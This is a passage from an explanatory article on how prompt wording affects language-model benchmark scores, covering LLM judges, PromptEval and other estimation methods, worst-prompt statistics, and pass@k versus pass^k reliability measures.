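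Written answers can have a similar problem. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the usual rule counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks when the answer key has "50 years". Replacing this rule with the judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the usual grader uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 with either method. A rule-based grader can therefore give stable results if it accepts every correct form of the answer.

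Hua and colleagues write that Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge still varied by 0.17 across templates with the judge. That range is too large for a standard deviation of 0.005, so one of the two figures must be wrong. For m templates with standard deviation s, the range is at most s√(2(m − 1)), which it reaches when one template lies at each extreme and the rest lie halfway between. With twelve templates and a standard deviation of 0.005, the maximum is about 0.023. The paper's results table gives a mean of 0.9027 and a standard deviation of 0.0046, so the small standard deviation is probably right. A range of 0.017 would fit it, so the decimal point in 0.17 may be misplaced.

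The correlation table also supports a weaker conclusion than the headline result from ARC-Challenge. On GPQA-Diamond, the judge-scored rankings of the four open models still had a correlation of only 0.50. The 0.90 figure includes the three commercial models. If these scored well above the open models, as they did on ARC-Challenge, the order of the two groups could stay the same across templates even while the order within each group changed.

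Hua and colleagues did not regrade the data from the earlier studies, so it is uncertain how far their argument explains those results. They did test an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the standard deviation of its scores fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 with the judge. Mizrahi and colleagues had graded their BIG-bench tasks by exact string matching, which is vulnerable to the same errors. It is less clear whether such errors affected the word puzzles. A program can easily check whether a word contains a letter, but it first has to find the right word in the reply.

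### Stable averages with unstable answers

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The students' verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 68% of the MATH questions and 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. On the rest, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so chance in word choice does not explain these differences.

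A model's average accuracy can be stable across prompt templates even when many of its individual answers change, because the changes cancel out. Suppose a model correctly answers each of 95 of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions (48%) with half of all templates, independently of the other questions. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(95 × 0.25), or about 4.9 questions, which is only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

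Agreement across all twelve templates is a strict criterion, and the 52% does not mean that the model was guessing on the rest. If each template had a 5% chance of changing the verdict on a question, independently of the others, all twelve would agree 0.95¹² of the time, or 54%. Hua and colleagues emphasise Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and was at least 0.67 on every benchmark, and they conclude that wording has minimal impact on correctness. That is reasonable for average accuracy on these tests, but whether the model answers a single hard question correctly may still depend on the phrasing.

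### Judges have prompts too

An LLM judge also works from a prompt, so replacing strict rules with a judge may introduce a new source of variation. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges a total of 880 items, each with two instructions that ask for the same decision. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Because judges sometimes disagree with themselves even on an identical prompt, the researchers measured

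loss from rewording = agreement on identical prompts − agreement across two wordings.

The average loss was 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, 5.7 when they judged whether statements were true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Models from one company tend to share weaknesses, so the researchers did not count them as independent evidence. With that correction, only the losses for coherence and truth were reliably above two points, the researchers' threshold for practical importance. Much of the coherence loss came from the five-point scale. The loss fell to 7.4 points when the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low.

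A very inconsistent judge can appear insensitive to wording. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating to an identical prompt only 67% of the time, and rewording the prompt lowered that rate by just 5.4 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded results from their averages when a judge gave the same rating to an identical prompt less than 90% of the time.

Hua and colleagues gave their judge an answer key, so it only had to decide whether a reply matched the key. None of the four tasks in *JudgeSense* provides one, so its experiment does not refute their findings. But Hua and colleagues' results show that the judge can affect apparent prompt sensitivity even when it has a key. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy across templates was 2.0 points when the model judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

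### Where wording still matters

Questions about beliefs have no answer key, so better grading cannot show whether a changed answer is right. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared how models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families answered three tests of knowledge and three surveys of political and social values. It measured *consistency*, the share of prompt variants that produced the model's most common answer to an item. Consistency averaged 84.9% on the knowledge tests and 78.7% on the surveys.

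| Change to the prompt | Knowledge tests | Value surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Spelling mistakes | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Different option labels | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Layout | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| Order of options | 48.5% | 32.8% |

The figures for option order may be unreliable because Kamal and colleagues explain how they converted substituted labels back to the original options but do not describe a similar step for reordered options. If they compared only the letters, a model that always chose the same option would appear inconsistent. Excluding the option-order row, the averages are about 91% and 86%, and the gap shrinks from 6.2 points to 4.6. Layout accounts for much of the remaining gap. A survey that uses one layout could therefore attribute to a model a political position that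 it would not express under another layout.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) provides weak evidence that wording could also matter a great deal in medicine. Alkaeed reworded questions from a medical exam benchmark and tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on 100 samples. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to about 96% when the vocabulary changed and to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. Some of the rewording may have altered the meaning, such as replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". Alkaeed warns of dangerous changes in clinical advice, but drops of two to six points in valid responses do not show how often such changes would occur.

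Sensitivity also varies with the type of model. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, split a model's score for the right answer into contributions from combinations of words, and measured how much these contributions changed between near-identical prompt templates. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in larger and instruction-tuned models, and when the prompt contained solved examples. It was higher in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. In the cases they examined, most of the large contributions changed substantially even when the answer stayed the same. The method measures internal scores, so it cannot show how much a rewording would lower accuracy.

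Leading models are large and instruction-tuned, which suggests they are less sensitive to wording than the models in the early studies. But none of these studies tested a current frontier model on questions with right answers. The newest model Hua and colleagues tested was GPT-4.1-mini, from April 2025. *JudgeSense* includes the more recent Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, but only as judges, so it does not measure how much rewording the prompt would change their own accuracy on a test.

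The best prompt is hard to identify even when grading is reliable. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts on GSM8K and MMLU with three small open models, repeating the ranking on five random subsets of the questions. With 200 questions per subset, the prompt that ranked first most often did so in one to three of the five subsets. The rankings as a whole were steadier, with mean Spearman correlations from 0.60 to 0.91, so the instability was mostly among the best prompts. Much of this instability is probably sampling noise, since an accuracy of 60% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

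Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest *lower confidence bound*, which is its mean score minus a penalty for variation between subsets. On subsets not used to make the choice, this rule did better than choosing the highest mean in six of 18 comparisons, worse in four and equally well in eight, which is little evidence of an advantage. Testing the leading prompts on more questions would reduce the noise directly.

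## Estimating the distribution across prompts from a fraction of the runs

An MMLU subject has about 250 items on average, so testing one model with 100 templates on every item takes 25,000 answers. An evaluator limited to the equivalent of two single-template runs gets 500 answers, or five per template if they are divided evenly. Since 2024, researchers have developed statistical methods for estimating the distribution of template scores from samples this small.

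### Why simple averaging fails

The obvious estimate of a template's accuracy is the share of its five answers that are right. If the true accuracy is 80%, this estimate has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5), or about 18 percentage points. If all 100 templates had this true accuracy, on average 33 would score 100%, 41 would score 80%, 20 would score 60% and 6 would score 40% or less. The evaluator would report a 5% quantile of 40% and a 95% quantile of 100%, even though the wording made no difference.

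The mean over all templates is much easier to estimate, because the 500 pooled answers give it a standard error of about 2 points. The spread is hard to estimate even after subtracting the expected noise. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points, their variance would be 25. Noise adds about 315 to that, and with 100 templates the estimate of the total variance has a standard error of nearly 50, about twice the variance the evaluator wants to know.

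Some of this noise comes from the choice of items, since a template that happens to get five hard items will look worse than it is. An evaluator who knew how hard each item was could correct for that.

### How PromptEval works

In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates item difficulty and template quality together. Let *Yᵢⱼ* be 1 if the language model answers item *j* correctly with template *i*, and 0 otherwise. With *n* items, the template's accuracy is *Aᵢ* = (1/n) Σⱼ *Yᵢⱼ*. For *m* templates, the distribution function *F(x)* is the share of templates that score *x* or less, and the quantile function *Q(p)* is the lowest score at which that share reaches *p*:

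F(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[Aᵢ ≤ x]

Q(p) = min{x : F(x) ≥ p}

With 100 templates, *Q*(5%) is the fifth-lowest score.

The first step is to choose which cells of the response table to fill. PromptEval picks a template with the fewest answers so far, then, from the items not yet run with that template, picks one with the fewest answers. It breaks ties at random and repeats this until the budget runs out. After 500 answers, each template has five and each item has about two. A purely random choice would give some templates one or two answers and others ten.

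The second step uses *item response theory*, a family of statistical models from educational testing that predict a correct answer from the ability of the answerer and the difficulty of the item. In PromptEval, the quality of the template, *θᵢ*, takes the place of ability, and *βⱼ* is the item's difficulty:

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

The chance of a right answer is 50% when the two are equal, and it rises with the difference between them.

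| | Easy item (β = 0.5) | Hard item (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Template A (θ = 2) | 82% | 27% |
| Template B (θ = 1.5) | 73% | 18% |

If template A were run only on hard items and template B only on easy ones, B would have a much higher simple average even if A were the better template. The formula can still rank A above B, provided that results from other templates show which items are hard.

PromptEval then finds the values of *θ* and *β* that make the observed answers most likely. It maximises the following sum over the filled cells, where *Pᵢⱼ* is the predicted chance of a right answer:

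Σ [Yᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ + (1 − Yᵢⱼ) log(1 − Pᵢⱼ)]

This is an ordinary logistic regression and takes a few seconds on a laptop. The simplest version, the Rasch model, has a separate number for every template and every item. In the example, it must estimate 350 numbers from 500 answers, which is very little data. Other versions calculate a template's quality as a weighted sum of descriptors of its text, *θᵢ* = ψᵀ*xᵢ*. The descriptors *xᵢ* may be counts of features such as colons and line breaks, or an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Maia Polo and colleagues used embeddings of 25 numbers. PromptEval then estimates one weight for each descriptor instead of one number for each template, and answers from one template help to estimate the quality of similar ones.

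Finally, PromptEval keeps the observed answers and fills each empty cell with its predicted probability:

Âᵢ = (1/n) (Σ_filled Yᵢⱼ + Σ_empty σ(θ̂ᵢ − β̂ⱼ))

Suppose the model answered all five sampled items correctly with one template, and the predictions for the other 245 items average 80%. The template's estimated accuracy is (5 + 196)/250, or 80.4%, whereas averaging only the five observed results would give 100%. Sorting the estimates for all 100 templates gives the quantiles.

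Since 98% of the cells are predictions, the result depends heavily on the formula. In that formula, a better template is better on every item. A template that helped with long questions and hurt with short ones would break this rule. Some of the resulting errors would cancel out in the template's average, but not necessarily all of them.

### When the estimates converge

Maia Polo and colleagues prove that PromptEval is *consistent*: as the numbers of templates and items both grow, each estimated quantile approaches the true one, and so does the distribution as a whole. The proof covers versions in which template quality and item difficulty are weighted sums of descriptors, under three conditions:

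1. The descriptors stay within a fixed bound.
2. Every template has the same number of unanswered items. That number grows without limit, and the number of templates grows more slowly than any exponential function of it.
3. The logistic formula is correct, and the fitted weights converge to the true ones.

The third condition assumes much of what an evaluator would want to show. Convergence of the weights is a standard result when the number of descriptors is fixed, but in the paper's experiments every item had its own difficulty parameter, so the number of parameters grew with the benchmark. The theorem also gives no margin of error for a particular budget, so the support for using 500 answers comes from experiments.

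### Results by benchmark and budget

Maia Polo and colleagues needed complete response tables to test the method. They produced one for MMLU and took the other two from Mizrahi and colleagues' study of paraphrases.

| Benchmark | Language models | Tasks | Templates per task | Items per task | Share of the table that 200 answers fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15 | 57 | 100 | about 250 on average | 0.81% |
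| BIG-bench Hard | 11 | 15 | 136–188 | 100 | 1.15% |
| LMENTRY | 16 | 10 | 226–259 | 26–100 | 0.88% |

They hid most of each table, ran PromptEval on budgets of 200 to 1,600 answers per task, and compared the estimates with the full data. They measured error mainly with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between the sorted true accuracies and the sorted estimates.

Every version of PromptEval did much better than simple averaging on all three benchmarks, and the versions with descriptors did best overall. Embeddings worked well on all three, while counts of punctuation and other features did poorly on LMENTRY. On MMLU, an embedding model trained on evaluation results improved estimates of the extreme quantiles and estimates at the smallest budgets, but training it required large amounts of data from other language models.

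The PromptEval versions with descriptors could estimate the median accurately from 200 answers, usually less than 1% of the number in a full evaluation. The 5% and 95% quantiles needed more answers. Overall, according to the paper, accurate quantile estimates take as many answers as two to four ordinary runs. Errors were larger on MMLU subjects with many items, where the same number of answers covers a smaller share of the template-item pairs. PromptEval's advantage over averaging shrank when the researchers kept only a fifth of the templates, because each remaining template then had five times as many answers.

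### Prompt sensitivity on MMLU

The complete MMLU table is itself a large study of prompt sensitivity. It covers 15 open language models from 2024 or earlier, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon. The 100 templates differ in separators, spacing and similar formatting.

Each model's average accuracy over all 57 subjects varied little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with all of them. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst templates was around 10 points for most models.

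Unstable answers that mostly cancel out, as in the GPQA-Diamond example above, could produce both results. If 20 of a subject's 100 items were unstable in that way, the model's accuracy would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points across templates. The best and worst of 100 normally distributed scores are typically about five standard deviations apart, so the spread would be about 11 points even if no template were better than another. If the same share of all 14,000 MMLU items were unstable, the spread would be only about 1 point.

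The templates had some consistent effects across subjects. Maia Polo and colleagues ranked the templates within each subject and used Kendall's *W* to measure how well the rankings agreed. Unrelated rankings from 57 subjects would give a *W* of about 0.02. The values ranged from 0.06 for Flan-T5-XXL to 0.45 for Gemma-7B-it, and *W* was below 0.2 for ten of the 15 models. For most models, a template that does well in one subject is only slightly more likely to do well in another. The two models with the highest agreement both did best with templates full of commas, one of which put a comma after almost every word. The best template differed between models.

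### One hundred prompts for a judge

Maia Polo and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge four language models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended requests, using 100 different judge prompts. The models were Cohere Command, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, all from 2024 or earlier. PromptEval with embeddings used about 2% of the judgements to estimate the distribution of each model's win rate across the prompts. Its average error was 1.2 to 1.4 points, compared with 6.5 to 7.7 for simple averaging.

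Some judge prompts produced higher scores for all four models. The prompts didn't affect every model equally, though, because the ranking changed under 36% of them. The researchers had chosen models of similar ability, so even small shifts could reorder them. The result is good evidence that one judge prompt can't settle a comparison between similar models, but weak evidence about models that differ widely in ability.

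### Later methods and their assumptions

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) object in *ReliableEval* that PromptEval assumes right-or-wrong scores, which suit generated text poorly. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using a threshold to convert fractional scores to 0 or 1, as they did for the judge. *ReliableEval* treats prompts as random draws from all rewordings that preserve the meaning, and estimates the mean and variance of accuracy across all those rewordings. The evaluator first runs a reference model on 100 draws, then finds the smallest number of draws that would usually bring the estimates within 0.01 of their values over all 100, and uses that number for every model.

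This method makes no assumption about item difficulty, but each draw requires a full run, and the number of draws needed depends on the model. On MMLU, the variance across prompts was 0.0002 for the reference model, Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.0031 for DeepSeek-V3, which correspond to standard deviations of about 1.4 and 5.6 points. By the usual formula, estimating the mean within one point with 90% probability takes about 6 draws for Llama and 84 for DeepSeek, so a number of draws based on the reference model can be too small for another model.

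The tolerance of 0.01 is also far too loose for the variance. The largest variance Lior and colleagues report on any benchmark is 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would be within the tolerance. In practice, their rule controls only the error in the mean. They conclude that leading models are substantially sensitive to prompts, but on MMLU, DeepSeek-V3 was much more sensitive than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose standard deviations were below one point.

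*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates the distribution without first estimating each template. The method assumes that every template has a fixed chance of success, and that these chances follow a mixture of one to four Beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. If every template had an 80% chance of success, their scores out of five would follow the pattern of 33, 41, 20 and 6 described above. If the scores vary more than that, the templates probably differ, and the method finds the mixture that best explains the extra variation.

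With 300 answers per MMLU subject, the Beta mixture's average error was 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for PromptEval without descriptors. The Beta mixture also did better than that version on all three benchmarks at every budget up to 1,500 answers. PromptEval with embeddings was more accurate than the Beta mixture on BIG-bench Hard and at the larger MMLU budgets.

An error of 8.5 points is large when the typical gap between the best and worst template is about 10. A rough calculation suggests that assigning every template the same pooled average would give an error of only about 3 points on a typical MMLU subject. With 300 answers, then, it is doubtful that either method estimates the spread on MMLU better than assuming that all templates score the same. Maia Polo and colleagues compared PromptEval only with separate averages for each template, which is an easy baseline to beat.

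The Beta mixture ignores differences in item difficulty, a simplification that Tironi and colleagues acknowledge. They also distinguish the spread in the templates' underlying chances of success, *θ*, from the spread in their scores on a finite test. If answers are independent,

Var(A) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)] / n.

With 250 items and chances of a correct answer near 80%, the last term alone gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Even a complete table of 25,000 answers can therefore show a spread among equally good templates, so an evaluator has to decide whether the distribution should describe benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy.

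Other methods reduce the number of runs by using results from other language models. *N²* (2025), a software package for filling gaps in tables, treats the 100 template scores for one model on one MMLU subject as a single entry, and predicts missing entries from similar models and subjects. It recovered the distributions with 30% of entries missing. This saves far fewer runs than PromptEval, but it requires no answers for the missing entries.

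Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use earlier models' results to predict which items a new model will get right. They then correct the average prediction using the prediction errors on a random sample of items. If the predictions average 70%, and the model does 10 points better than predicted on a uniform sample, the estimate is 80%. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased however poor the predictions are, and the confidence interval is also valid if the sample is large enough. In their experiments, the method matched the precision of uniform sampling with as few as a fifth of the queries.

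PromptEval has no such correction, so a wrong formula can bias its results. But Wu and colleagues estimate one model's accuracy on a fixed set of items, not a distribution over templates. Their method could be extended to the mean of a template-by-item table by treating each cell as an item, but it would still not give a 5% quantile. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) also provides confidence intervals on a fixed budget, but it divides the budget between items and repeated runs, not templates.

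| Method | What it estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| PromptEval | Accuracy of every template in a pool | Template quality and item difficulty combine by the logistic formula |
| *ReliableEval* | Mean and variance over possible rewordings | All rewordings are equally likely, and the reference model is typical |
| Beta mixture | Distribution over templates | Each template has the same chance of success on every item |
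| *N²* | Missing distributions for pairs of model and subject | Similar models and subjects have similar distributions |
| Wu and colleagues' method | One model's accuracy on a fixed set of items | The sample is random, with known probabilities, and large |

### Choosing and weighting the templates

None of these methods determines which templates to include. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that the problem of choosing one prompt becomes the problem of choosing a set. Adding a single template can change the result substantially. Messing attributed 2.7% of the variance on MMLU to wording, based on four templates with accuracies from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off early. Including this template and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%.

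Messing excluded the fifth template under a rule that all templates must keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. That rule is sensible when the aim is to measure knowledge. Someone testing a product might want to include prompts without format instructions, because real users write them, but would need a grader that can handle the replies. PromptEval reproduces any grading errors in the response table, so better estimation can't replace the choice of templates and grader.

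The distribution also depends on how the templates are weighted. PromptEval's distribution function counts every template equally, and Lior and colleagues treat all rewordings as equally likely, but users write some prompts more often than others. In the earlier example of eleven templates, the one that scored 41% has a weight of 9%, and the mean is 70.5%. If 30% of users wrote prompts like that one and the rest were evenly divided among the other ten, the mean would be 64% and the 25% quantile would be 41%. If only 1% did, the mean would be 73% and even the 5% quantile would be 68%. An evaluator with data on real usage could reweight PromptEval's estimates to match without collecting more answers.

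Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as the low end for a user who knows little about prompting. They did not test this interpretation on users, and their MMLU templates give little support for it. A novice is more likely to leave out information or make spelling mistakes than to choose an unusual separator. An expert can test prompts and write new ones, so they could do better than every template in the pool. But an expert who couldn't test prompts would struggle to pick a template from the top 5%, because the best templates differed between models and, for most models, between subjects. Without data on how novices and experts write prompts, the 5% quantile can be read only as the fifth-worst result among 100 templates that a researcher chose.

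## Measuring the low end: worst prompts and repeated success

The bottom of a score distribution matters most when nobody is there to catch failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts tools that assist a person with *agents* that act on their own. A programmer reviews a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, so a bad one wastes a little time. A customer-service agent may issue a wrong refund before anyone notices. A system that succeeds 90% of the time can therefore be useful as an assistant but too unreliable to work unsupervised.

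Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same identifiable set of tasks and the other fails on different tasks each time. Operators can plan around only the first agent's failures, for example by giving those tasks to people.

### Minimum, low quantile and tail mean

The simplest low-end statistic is the minimum, the score on the worst prompt tried. Like the prompt spread, it depends on how many prompts the evaluator tries. Suppose template scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 3.

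| Templates tried | Expected minimum |
|---|---|
| 10 | 75 − 1.54 × 3 = 70.4 |
| 100 | 75 − 2.51 × 3 = 67.5 |
| 1,000 | 75 − 3.24 × 3 = 65.3 |

A model tested on 100 templates would have a minimum score about 3 points lower than an equally good model tested on 10. The minimum therefore means little unless evaluators also report how many templates they used and how they chose them.

The 5% quantile does not drift in this way. In the example it is 75 − 1.645 × 3, or 70.1, and extra templates (or a method such as PromptEval) only make the estimate more precise. But it does not reflect how low the scores below it are. Suppose the five lowest of 100 template scores are 67, 68, 69, 69 and 70 for one model, and 40, 40, 40, 40 and 70 for another. The 5% quantile, here the fifth-lowest score, is 70 for both. The *tail mean*, the average of a stated worst share of the results, is 68.6 for the first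 model and 46 for the second. However, the tail mean rests on very few scores. The worst 5% of the eleven templates in the earlier box plot would be about half a template.

Chance lowers the minimum as well. If 100 templates all had a true accuracy of 75%, and each were tested on its own sample of 250 items, the expected minimum would be about 68%, nearly as low as in the example. Retesting the worst template on new items shows how much of its low score was due to chance. The same problem affects *worst-group accuracy*, the minimum over subgroups, when the groups are small.

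### The worst wording of each request

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, took the lowest score across paraphrases separately for each request. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each of 100 user requests, then checked and corrected the paraphrases by hand. A GPT-4 model scored each answer by estimating the chance that it was better than a GPT-4 answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all now far out of date.

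Llama-2-70B-chat had an average win rate of 29.2%. The average was 9.4% when only the worst of the eleven wordings of each request counted, and 54.9% when only the best counted. The worst wording differed from request to request, so the 9.4% was not the result of any single style of wording. Averaging the results for each template first and then taking the lowest average would give a much less extreme figure, because good and bad results on single requests would partly cancel out.

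The study also shows how the minimum falls as wordings are added, on real data:

| Wordings per request | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average worst win rate | 29.2% | 21.0% | 14.0% | 9.9% | 9.4% |

Cao and colleagues judged ten paraphrases sufficient because the curve was levelling off. But the eleventh wording lowered the result by another half a point, so 9.4% is not a lower bound.

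It is also unclear how many of the worst wordings were bad in themselves. The same wording was worst for all three Llama models on 2% of requests, and for both Gemma models on 13%. If each model's worst wording were a random pick from the eleven, these figures would be about 1% and 9%. Kendall's *W* for the seven models' rankings of the wordings was 0.24, while unrelated rankings would average 1/7, or 0.14. The models therefore agreed only slightly more than by chance. Cao and colleagues conclude that the worst prompt is specific to each model and very hard to identify in advance. Many of the low scores may instead have come from a single unlucky answer or judgement. Collecting several answers to the same wording would help to distinguish the two explanations.

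The researchers also tried to raise the worst scores. One method averaged the model's next-word probabilities over all eleven wordings to produce a single answer per request. They report that it raised Llama-2-70B-chat's worst score by 22 points, to 31.4%. But since the method leaves only one answer per request, rather than eleven to take the worst of, it is fairer to compare its score with the original average. Compared with that average, scores rose 2 points for the 70B model and 3 for the 7B model, and fell 7 for the 13B model.

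Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, found that Llama-2-13b-chat's answer quality tended to drop more when the worst paraphrase was further from the original in the model's internal representation, though the correlation was weak (0.36). They then trained other models to tolerate such shifts, which raised the worst-case win rate by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

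Low-end statistics can also describe repeated attempts at a single prompt. Suppose attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and the chance that all of them succeed is

pass^k = pᵏ.

At a success rate of 90% per attempt, pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, and pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%. Pass@4 is relevant when someone can check the answers and keep a good one, as with code that has tests, while pass^4 is relevant when every answer will be used.

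An evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate both measures from *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded. Imagine drawing *k* of the *n* attempts without putting any back. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

With five successes in six attempts, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

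A benchmark's pass^k is an average over its items. Readers can't calculate it from mean accuracy, because two models with the same accuracy can have very different pass^k scores.

| | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Worst item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: succeeds 90% of the time on every item | 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 90% |
| Model B: always succeeds on nine items in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |

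Model B is better by pass^4 and worse by the minimum over items. It is the safer choice for an operator who can recognise the tenth kind of item and send it to a person. But a user with that kind of request will never get a right answer from Model B, while Model A would probably succeed on a retry.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) combines repeated attempts with changes to the prompt. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change names, order or images but require the same skill. One prompt asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Images appear in 79 of the families.

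The researchers ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers against a key. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers graded as wrong and flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct.

For a single prompt, six attempts give these values of pass^4:

| Correct answers out of six | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^4 | 100% | 33% | 7% | 0% |

*Family pass^4* estimates the chance that all 16 attempts (four per prompt) succeed. It is the product of the four prompts' pass^4 values, and one wrong answer among a family's 24 lowers it from 100% to 33%. *Family pass@4* is the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds. The difference between the two is the *family reliability gap*.

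| Model | pass@1 (accuracy) | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

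The gap ranged from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Small differences in accuracy between models became large differences in family pass^4. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in accuracy and 29.4 points behind in family pass^4. Part of that difference comes from refusals, which the benchmark counts as failures. If Claude Opus 5.5's refusals and cut-off answers were counted as correct, its family pass^4 would rise to 67.4%.

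Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models usually have the ability to do these tasks but don't use it consistently. Family pass@4 is weak evidence for this, because a model that always solved one prompt in a family and never solved the other three would still score 100%. The single-prompt columns are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 differ by only 0.4 points, so it failed nearly the same prompts every time, roughly eleven of the 544. It resembles Model B. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the difference is 31 points, so it often got a prompt right on some attempts and wrong on others. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed all six times.

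Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four prompts. If failures on a family's prompts were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 of 93.8% would imply a family pass^4 of 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, which is close to the actual 80.5%. Family pass^4 is therefore low mainly because small error rates compound over four prompts.

Different models often failed the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. 78 of the 108 attempts at that variant failed, compared with 11 failures across the other three prompts combined. The variant may be particularly difficult, or it may have a fault that the researchers missed when they checked the family by hand.

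#### Errors in visual perception

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, although only 58% of the prompts had images. The two most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). These figures are approximate because Claude Fable 5.2 assigned the causes after reading one failed answer for each model and prompt. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the exercise, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% of the errors to perception.

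Higher reasoning effort helped Gemini 4 Carbon much less on visual tasks than on mathematical and algorithmic ones. Moving from low to high effort raised its family pass^4 from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks and from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic ones. At high effort, the model was therefore weaker on visual tasks. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual questions (84%) and least accurate on the mathematical and algorithmic ones (76%), measured on the full set of candidate questions.

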